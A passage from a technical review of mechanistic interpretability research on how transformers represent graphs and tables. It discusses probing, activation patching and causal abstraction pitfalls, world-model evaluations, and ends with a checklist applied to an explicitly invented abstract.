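In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in undirected graphs of up to 10 nodes. The models reached 99.42% accuracy on new graphs, while one-layer models couldn't learn the task. Two layers leave almost no room to climb through a graph or merge paths layer by layer.

They propose that the first layer gives each edge a position in space, and the second chooses the edge closest to the goal. The positions come from the line graph, in which every edge of the original graph becomes a point and two points are linked if their edges share a node. If $k_i$ is the number of links at point $i$, the normalised Laplacian of the line graph is the matrix

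$$\bar{L}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = j \\ -1/\sqrt{k_i k_j} & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are linked} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Its eigenvectors serve as coordinates. Those with the smallest eigenvalues above zero put well-connected edges close together. Take the path a-b-c-d and add a dead end, e, next to a. The first of these eigenvectors gives each edge one coordinate:

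```
ea 0.58    ab 0.41    bc -0.41    cd -0.58
```

The algorithm goes from a to d without searching along a path. It first compares the edges at a with cd, the only edge at d. Edge ab is closer to cd (0.99) than ea is (1.15), so the algorithm takes ab to b. There, bc is 0.17 from cd, so it takes bc to c and then cd to d.

The evidence is mostly correlational. In the second layer, some heads attend to edges at the current node and others to edges at the goal, as the algorithm requires. In the model with four heads, distances between edge activations had a 0.92 correlation with distances in the line graph's coordinates. But a model that stored ordinary distances between edges would probably also show a high correlation, because edges that are close in the graph tend to be close in these coordinates. Cohen and colleagues didn't patch any activations to see whether the model would take a different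 route.

Better evidence comes from testing a prediction that activations should need at least as many numbers as the graph has edges to represent the whole Laplacian. A graph of 10 nodes has up to 45 edges. Models with 64 numbers per activation learned the task, and a model with 32 didn't. With 32 numbers, training still worked when graphs had at most 25 edges but failed at 35. However, any method that stores something separate about every edge might show a similar limit.

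The algorithm alone found shortest paths for 99.32% of the test set, almost the same accuracy as the transformer. This figure may overstate the algorithm's accuracy. One coordinate was enough for about 80% of graphs, and the researchers used more for the rest, apparently as many as each graph needed to give the right path, whereas a transformer can't check its answer and try again with more coordinates.

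### Circuit tracing, and graphs that a model remembers

In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) looked for a mechanism common to several graph tasks. Circuit tracing replaces a model's feed-forward networks with transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce the same outputs with only a few units active at a time, making them easier to interpret. Researchers then work backwards from a prediction to the units and tokens that contributed to it. The result describes the replacement model, so it applies to the original only to the extent that the two match.

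Researchers found a process they call token merging in five-layer GPT-2 models. To continue a path from node 4 to node 7, for example, a model combined the edges (4, 5) and (5, 7) and predicted 5. Merging also occurred when the nodes had attributes and when the task was to find triangles. In path-finding, it happened mainly in the first two layers for sparser graphs and in the third for denser ones.

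This is a much weaker claim than a claim of backward chaining. Any method that finds the path has to combine those two edges somewhere, so token merging is compatible with climbing, merging sets and probably other methods. The study also doesn't report changing the merged tokens to see whether the path changes.

The other finding, structural memorisation, is more useful to anyone who trains probes. All the training graphs in a task were parts of one large graph, so the models could memorise it. A trained model could output a node's neighbours when given only the node, without any edges. In one experiment the large graph had 10 nodes, and each prompt left out 40% or 60% of its edges. The model learned to find paths in the complete graph before it learned to use only the edges in the prompt.

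A probe for adjacency would do well on such a model, but its success wouldn't show that the model had read the prompt. With 192 numbers per activation, the embeddings already contained all the neighbours before the first layer, whereas with 96 the information was spread over several layers. A probe at layer 0 would therefore reveal the problem in the wider model but could miss some of it in the narrower one. Giving every graph new random node names prevents the problem in both models.

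### Why similar tasks lead to different algorithms

| Study | Graphs | Relevant feature of the setup | Layers | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Trees of 16 nodes | Separate tokens for parents and children | 6 | Climb from the goal |
| Saparov and colleagues | Directed, without loops | No causal mask | 6 | Merge reachable sets |
| Cohen and colleagues | Undirected, up to 10 nodes | A marker after every edge | 2 | Compare distances between edges |
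| Dai, Lo and colleagues | Pieces of one large graph | The same edges recur in training | 5 | Combine edges, recall neighbours |

Which methods can work depends on the type of graph. Climbing from node to parent suits trees because each node has one parent, but in an undirected graph with loops a model would have to keep track of many routes. Two layers are too few to follow a long path one edge at a time, though they can compare distances that are already in the activations. Tokenisation determines where a model can store information. Cohen and colleagues' models can store each edge in the marker that follows it. They mention earlier work in which models used distances between nodes instead, possibly because the graphs were represented differently.

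These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. The exception is the training distribution, which Saparov and colleagues changed while keeping the architecture the same. The methods may also be more similar than their names suggest. When Brinkmann and colleagues' model joins two chains at a shared node, it is doing much the same thing as merging reachable sets.

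### TabPFN is not a language model

TabPFN predicts one column of a table from the others. It receives example rows with that column filled in and a new row with it missing, such as a list of flats with prices and then a flat whose price is unknown. It predicts the missing value in a single pass, without changing its weights. It reads numbers instead of text and was trained only on synthetic tables.

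TabPFN's layers alternate between attention across rows and attention across columns. A language model has to infer from pipes and line breaks which values share a column, but TabPFN gets this arrangement from its architecture. Evidence about TabPFN can therefore show what a transformer does with the values once the layout is known, but not how a language model finds a row or a column.

In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave TabPFN v2 tables generated by simple formulas and probed for quantities in those formulas. For the formula $z = \alpha x + \beta y$, they tried to recover the coefficients α and β. When each pair of coefficients had its own table, the probe failed even on its training data. It succeeded when they combined all the tables into one, with an extra column indicating which coefficients applied. But as they point out, the probe may only have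 identified which original table each row came from. Testing it on coefficients absent from its training data would settle this.

They also used $z = a \cdot b + c$ and found that a linear probe could recover the product $a \cdot b$ in the middle layers, with a sharp rise at layer 6. They take this as evidence that TabPFN calculates the product first and then adds $c$. But $z$ was already linearly decodable at layer 5, and $c$ is an input, so a linear probe can get the product by subtracting $c$ from $z$, even if the model never computed the product as a separate step.

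Probes with more hidden layers did worse, which the researchers see as a sign that the product is encoded linearly. A deeper probe can also represent any linear function, so its lower score more likely reflects overfitting or poor training. The study includes no interventions.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (the two first authors are different people), did intervene, in the newer TabPFN-2.5. They used the same formula and a harder one, the square of the sum of 50 columns. The model has 18 layers, each with three heads for attention across columns. The largest effects of removing a single head, in standard deviations, were:

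| Head | $a \cdot b + c$ | Square of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.023 (layer 15) |
| 1 | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.035 (layer 17) |
| 2 | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.074 (layer 16) |

The researchers emphasise that head 2 matters most in both tasks, but that its effect peaks in the first layer in the first task and near the last layer in the second, perhaps because the second task is more complex. The shift is smaller than this suggests, since removing head 2 from layer 0 in the second task still had an effect of 0.066. In layer 0, head 0's attention was as narrow as head 2's, yet removing head 0 did almost nothing.

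Other results in the study are weaker. Replacing all activations after a layer restored the clean prediction at every layer. This would happen in any network, because everything after the replacement is identical to the clean run, so it doesn't support the researchers' interpretation that the information is distributed.

They also report that the model hardly needs the part of its input that holds c, although c accounts for half the variance of $a \cdot b + c$. According to the appendix, preprocessing expands the three columns to seven, and the model groups these in threes. The groups therefore can't correspond to a, b and c. The group labelled c may contain only a technical column that preprocessing added, which would explain the result.

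They tried to steer the model by averaging the difference between activations with the product and activations with b set to zero, then adding it to new runs, but the predictions barely changed. They suggest that TabPFN has no general direction for "multiply" because it works out each task from its example rows. Much of the difference could also have cancelled out in the average, whatever the architecture, because b is positive as often as it is negative. They call the result preliminary.

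Two other papers on TabPFN show part of the same process by examining attention. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found that attention was concentrated on the two informative columns by the last layer, with little on the random ones. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering* (2026) trained a probe on the attention weights between columns to detect which columns cause others. The probe scored 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, and did no better in later layers than in the first.

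Like graph models, table models can solve the same task in different ways. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN makes its final choice by a weighted vote. If its attention to three example rows is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and their labels are yes, no and yes, "yes" wins with 0.7. TabICL, a similar model, instead compares the new row with a typical representation of each class and picks the closest class.

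### From questions to database queries

In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) studied models that are closer to ordinary language models. They fine-tuned three pretrained language models, with 33 million to 1 billion parameters, to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The prompt contains an instruction and a schema, which lists the table's name and columns but not its rows. For example, "Show me the salary from employees" should become `SELECT salary FROM employees`. Harder tasks add sorting, counting, filters and joins between tables.

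To find out where the smallest model gets table and column names, the researchers first changed the names in either the instruction or the schema. The model took the table name from the schema and the column names from the instruction. This works at the simplest level because the names always match, so the model never has to connect the instruction to the schema. The researchers therefore made versions with synonyms, in which "earnings" in the instruction has to become "salary" in the query.

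To find the parts of the model that do this, they used edge attribution patching. Instead of patching every connection between components separately, the method estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient:

$$\Delta = (e_{corrupted} - e_{clean}) \cdot \nabla_e L$$

Here $e$ is what passes along the connection and $L$ is the score for the task. The researchers kept the attention heads at the ends of the most important connections, removed all others and measured the remaining accuracy. In the smallest model, 14 heads across two layers preserved 85.4% on the simplest queries.

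A second method found another set of heads that works. It used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into features that are rarely active, and selected nine heads, all in the first layer. These heads preserved 80.64% with the feed-forward networks in place. The two sets overlap more than chance would predict, but the second result makes it doubtful that the second layer's heads are essential for most of these queries.

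In the larger models, the important connections often involved feed-forward networks, and the few heads that the first method selected preserved only 5% to 10% of accuracy. Harrasse and colleagues then kept every layer that contained an important head. In the model with 500 million parameters, they kept 14 layers, which gave an accuracy of 71.6%. Identifying 14 complete layers does little to explain how the model does the task, and this model is still much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B.

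### What carries over to general language models

Some of the components have known or possible counterparts in large language models. Pretrained language models have heads that copy information from the previous token, and Brinkmann and colleagues' model uses a similar head to join each parent to its child. Storing information in commas may also have a counterpart in tables, where delimiters seem to carry the column count. A language model may have memorised a well-known graph or table in the same way that Dai, Lo and colleagues' models memorised theirs.

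None of these studies shows that a general language model carries out any of the complete algorithms: climbing trees, merging reachable sets or placing edges by the eigenvectors of a line graph. Saparov and colleagues repeated their training with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" in place of edges, and learning proceeded much as before. Wording alone is therefore not an obstacle, but those models had never read anything else. A general model has other ways to answer and a causal mask, it may split a node's name into several tokens, and it has no separate tokens for parents and children.

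Researchers could test for backward chaining directly in open-weight models. They could give Llama 3.1 8B many random trees with single-token names, check that it finds the first step without written reasoning, and train probes at the last token for the goal's parent, grandparent and so on. If the model works backward from the goal, the probes should decode these ancestors in that order in successive layers. Swapping activations between two trees that share an ancestor should then leave the answer unchanged, as long as the trees also share the current node and its next step. Swapping between trees with different ancestors should change the answer to the branch that leads to the other tree's goal.

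## What a finding shows about reasoning

Suppose a linear probe can read the column of every cell from a model's activations. To conclude that the model reasons over the table, researchers would have to establish four things:

1. The probe's score beats its baselines.
2. Altering the representation changes the model's answers in the way its content predicts.
3. The effect holds for new table sizes, formats and names.
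4. The same representation serves different tasks.

Each of these claims can look true when it isn't. The best-documented cases come from sentence classifiers, a name-completion task, taxi routes and simulated planets, but the same mistakes are easy to make with tables and graphs in a prompt.

### A good score for something the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) controlled which information their networks needed to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They trained comparison networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

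A probe then had to tell past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing gives 50% (accuracy in %):

| Network | Trained on mixed tenses | Trained on past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| Recurrent, average state | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Recurrent, maximum state | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 |

The researchers repeated this for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. The two scores differed by at most 2.7 points in all twelve comparisons.

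Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When one recurrent network started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above chance, and the scores with random vectors were also about the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

In an artificial version of the task, a network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. Half of the strings, chosen at random, also contained the letter c, which was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still tell which strings contained a c, with accuracy well above chance. It did worse on networks with smaller activations, even though those networks did the main task equally well. Networks may therefore keep irrelevant information because they have room for it.

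These networks weren't transformers, and they hadn't learned from nearly as much text as a general language model, for which keeping track of columns has probably been useful somewhere, if only for predicting line breaks. A probe that finds the column has therefore probably found something that was useful in training. As in the work of Ravichander and colleagues, though, the probe's score can't show whether the model needs the column for the question at hand. The same is true of graph representations that can be decoded but don't affect the model's output.

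Their design would also work for tables. One could train two small transformers on the same tables, one to return the value in a named column and the other to say whether a value occurs anywhere in the table. If a probe could identify the column equally well in both, its score would not be evidence that the model uses this information.

### Patching through a route the model doesn't use

An intervention can fail in a less obvious way when it changes only part of an activation. To patch along a single direction $v$ of length one, researchers replace the activation $h_B$ with

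$$h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

where $h_A$ comes from another run. This copies the value along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. Distributed alignment search, the method proposed in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds such directions by gradient descent, adjusting them until patching has the predicted effect as often as possible.

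Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can have this effect without carrying the information in normal use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden units with the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Here is what happens when we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

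| Patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along the sum of the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit's value differs between runs but has no effect on the output. The second unit is always zero, although it would affect the output if it weren't. Patching along the sum of these two units takes the difference from the first and writes half of it into the second, which activates a dormant pathway. The patch therefore produces the right output through two units that contribute nothing when the network runs normally.

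Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model gets an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John hands a bottle of milk to somebody, and it has to add the name "Mary". Earlier work had traced the answer to attention heads that pass on the order of the names, and had found no significant role for the feed-forward network in layer 8. The researchers searched for a direction encoding this order, both inside that network and in the residual stream just after it. The scores below show how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed, so a score above 100% means that on average it preferred the wrong name:

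| What the patch copies | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | -8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward network, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the network's output weights don't transmit. Copying the entire activation, which must include any information about the names' order, slightly strengthened the correct answer. The search could find a direction with a stronger effect even after the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones.

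Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard these effects as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. Their main argument is that the third unit in the toy network, the one direction that everybody accepts, would also fail the test. They calculate that the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5 if we remove the part of that direction that the output weights ignore.

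After this calculation, the remaining part of the direction has a length of less than one. The patching formula requires a length of one, and Wu and colleagues note that Makelov's code rescales the remaining part. With rescaling, the patch gives 5 again, so the third unit passes the test. The sum of the first two units also passes, because the toy network has only one output and removing the ignored part turns both directions into the same one. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

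The objection about effect size is stronger. The patch in the feed-forward network changed the predicted name in only about 4% of cases, compared with about 70% in the residual stream when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment. They interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. A score near 50% can also mean very little, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components may contribute to the same task and that three with this effect would together change the answer.

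Nobody disputes the measurements, and in practice the two sides would ask for similar evidence. A study should test its direction on examples that the search didn't use, report how often the answer changes to the predicted one, and compare the result with that of copying the whole component. The residual stream is also a safer place to patch than the inside of a feed-forward network, because every update at a token passes through the stream.

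The patches in the cell-location study copied whole activations or the outputs of whole heads, which avoids the problem. A steering vector made by averaging differences between activations is also at less risk, because a dormant part doesn't vary and so drops out of the average. (Multiplying the vector by eight, as in the experiment with column headers, can still push activations outside their normal range.)

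### Maps that can fit any algorithm

These searches use a method called causal abstraction. Researchers write down an algorithm, match its variables to parts of a network's activations, and swap those parts between runs. If the answers change as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

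Most work of this kind allows only linear matches, such as a direction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) removes that restriction and finds accuracies above 80% even in randomly initialised models, which have learned nothing. It concludes that causal abstraction becomes vacuous without some limit on the match.

In the running table example, suppose the activation after "How old is Ben?" contains enough information to reconstruct the whole prompt. A flexible enough map could reconstruct the table, count the columns, change column two to column three, and output an activation that makes the model say "Rome". The experiment would succeed perfectly, but the map would have done the counting. A powerful probe raises the same worry, but the map also writes its result back into the model, so an intervention no longer settles whether the model does the counting itself.

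Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem but assumes that the model stores its variables linearly. The curved representations of rows and columns described earlier suggest that this assumption can be wrong. There is no general solution, but a study can fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model and to a deliberately wrong algorithm. If either fits nearly as well, the match is not evidence for the proposed algorithm.

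### Good routes from an incoherent map

Even an effect that passes these tests may fail under new conditions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example listed a start, a destination and the compass direction of each turn between them. One model learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random walks.

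All three models gave valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of start and destination. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

A high share of legal moves is weak evidence that a model has a coherent map. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after either one. A perfect model gets 1 on this compression score, and the three models scored 0.10, 0.05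 and 0.50.

The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so random mistakes don't explain the result.

Detours had an even clearer effect. When the researchers replaced 1% of the moves with the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10% of the moves, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still completed 51% of its routes when they replaced 75% of the moves.

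Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside these models and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. They changed its activations so that they indicated a different intersection, one move from the destination. In a test of 200 such cases, the model then chose the right move from the new intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections. A linear probe could also predict which intersection each legal move leads to. The results for the other two models were much worse:

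| Training routes | Average probe accuracy (2024) | Compression (2024) | Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time (2026) | Streets recovered by a probe (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Altered shortest | 92% | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The probe accuracies of 91% and 92% hid a large difference. An average over test routes can be high because busy intersections dominate it or because many intersections fall just short of 90%. The two studies also decoded positions in different ways. For graphs in a prompt, a probe's accuracy for each node is worth reporting as well as the average.

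According to Beckmann and colleagues, the random-walk model's routes look bad despite its good map because the model loses track of where it is. The activations for thousands of intersections overlap, and when the signal for the current one weakens, the signal for another can become dominant and lead to an illegal turn. This happens especially on rides that are at least 60 moves in and still at least 20 from the destination. Such states make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test in which the map appeared incoherent. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test pairs for a similar reason, so that failures of long-range planning wouldn't look like errors in the map.

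The compression score is open to the same objection. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and the activations identified the correct shared intersection in all of them. Even so, 94 of the pairs failed the test because of later errors in the continuations.

But the explanation is incomplete. When the researchers strengthened the correct position after every move, which requires knowing where the taxi is, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression only from 0.524 to 0.691. The original conclusion looks right for the two models trained on shortest routes.

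A failure on larger tables or renamed graphs therefore has at least two possible causes. The model may lack the representation, or it may have one that it can't apply reliably. Probing and patching under the conditions where the model fails can help to distinguish these causes. Answers under ordinary conditions aren't enough to distinguish them, since the model that gave the best routes had one of the worst maps.

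Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. The paper says that no model exceeded 0.40, but its own table gives 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B. These models are now old. The test also didn't examine their internals, so it can't show which of the two causes applied.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

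Newton's laws determine both where a planet will go and the force on it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether being able to predict a planet's position helps a transformer predict the force. They trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of simulated orbits until its position predictions had an R² above 0.9999, then fine-tuned it to predict forces.

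The researchers searched for a formula that fitted the predicted forces. They ran the search on five samples of simulated solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is a mass. The search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

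The comparison was somewhat unfair because the transformer may have lacked information that the comparison model was given. The force on a light planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit hardly depends on that mass. This missing information can't fully explain the result, though, because three of the five formulas leave out distance, which is plainly visible in the orbits.

The researchers tested the board game Othello in a more general way. They fine-tuned models on many small datasets in which each board position had a random label. A model that relies on the board should give the same prediction for two games that lead to the same position, and usually different predictions for different positions. Pretraining on Othello improved consistency for the same position in four of five architectures, the transformer being the exception. In all five, it lowered the score for telling positions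 apart. (An untrained network can do well on the second score just by being erratic.)

The models tended to confuse positions that had the same legal moves. A model fine-tuned to reproduce the board often got the board wrong but still got the legal moves right. It seemed to have learned enough about the board to choose the next move, which was all its training had required.

A table model could have the same limitation. It might keep a column index good enough for placing the next pipe or looking up one cell, but use something else to compare two columns.

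The taxi model complicates this interpretation because its activations also grouped intersections by their legal moves, yet individual intersections could still be decoded and affected its choices. A model can therefore group intersections and still have a detailed map. Fine-tuning is also an indirect test, because it changes the model's weights and measures what the model learns easily, while the question is often what the model already does.

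For tables and graphs, one could apply the same intervention to several tasks without changing the weights. Suppose 52 is in the age column and the city column is to its right. Moving the representation of 52 one column to the right should make the model answer "city" when asked which column contains 52, and should also change its answer when asked how many numbers the age column contains. In the graph a-b-c-d, moving d next to a should change the model's answers about both the distance from a to d and the first step of the route. The closest existing result comes from removing 20 row heads from Qwen3-4B, which ruined its answers to questions about one row and about several rows, but these are nearly the same task.

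### Larger models, written reasoning and code

Most of the evidence on tables and graphs comes from open-weight models with at most about 32 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the activations. Developers can study their own closed models, as in the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but outsiders usually see only the answers. A mechanism found in one model also may not carry over to a larger one, since even Qwen and Llama models of similar size gave different results for cell lookup.

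The inputs are small as well. The tables in the cell-location study had at most 20 rows and 20 columns, and many of the graphs have 16 nodes. The map of Manhattan is much larger, but it never appears in a prompt, and the models that learned it learned nothing else.

Most experiments also examine a single forward pass, often the one that produces the first token of the answer. A deployed system may write pages of reasoning first. If it writes "Ben is in the second row, so his age is 52", it no longer has to find the cell when it gives the final answer, and a probe at the last token of the prompt would miss the lookup. Researchers would have to probe and patch while the model writes its reasoning, as Zhong and colleagues did when they nudged Qwen3-4B towards the correct proof. They could also edit the reasoning itself, such as by changing "second" to "first", and see whether the answer changes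 to match.

In a system that runs code, the model may not look up the cell itself. It could read only the headers and write a line of Python that selects the age where the name is Ben. It would then not need to count pipes, though it could still get the answer wrong by misunderstanding a header. A finding about lookup in a forward pass is therefore weak evidence of how accurate such a system is.

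### A checklist, applied to an invented abstract

The following abstract is made up, but its claims and omissions resemble those in real papers:

> We study how a 14-billion-parameter language model reads Markdown tables with 10 rows and 10 columns. A linear probe at layer 20 predicts the column of each cell in unseen tables with R² = 0.97, compared with 0.41 for token position alone. Adding a vector that represents moving one column to the right changes the model's answer on 62% of lookup questions, and on 38% of questions the new answer is the value one column to the right. Random vectors of the same length change 9% of answers. The probe also works on HTML tables (R² = 0.95). We conclude that language models reason over tables using an internal coordinate system.

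| Question to ask | What the abstract reports | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model answer well, and does it need the table to do so? | Nothing | Check the paper for accuracy, and for results without the table |
| Does the probe beat its baselines on unseen tables? | 0.97 against 0.41 for position | The column is decodable beyond what position gives away |
| How many cells does the probe get right? | Only R² | The typical error is 0.50 columns, so about 68% |
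| Do the answers change to the predicted value? | For 38% of questions | The vector often works as predicted |
| Could general disruption explain the changes? | Random vectors change 9% | Not most of them |
| How did the researchers find the vector? | Nothing | A search for the largest effect could have found an unused route |
| Does the effect hold for new sizes, formats and names? | Only the probe, and only on HTML | The column is decodable in HTML, but its use there is untested |
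| Does the same vector work in other tasks? | Only lookups | There is no evidence of a general coordinate system |
| Which models does the conclusion cover? | "Language models" | The experiment covers one |

The 38% figure is the best evidence here, because if the changed answers had been spread evenly over the other nine values in the row, only about 7% of all questions would have received the value one column to the right. But for another 24% of questions, the answer changed to something the coordinate system doesn't predict, so the vector also disrupts the model or moves it by the wrong amount.

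If the paper fills the gaps about accuracy and the choice of vector, the strongest conclusion it supports is that this model encodes a cell's column at layer 20, and that this information affects which value the model returns when it looks up a cell in a 10-by-10 Markdown table.
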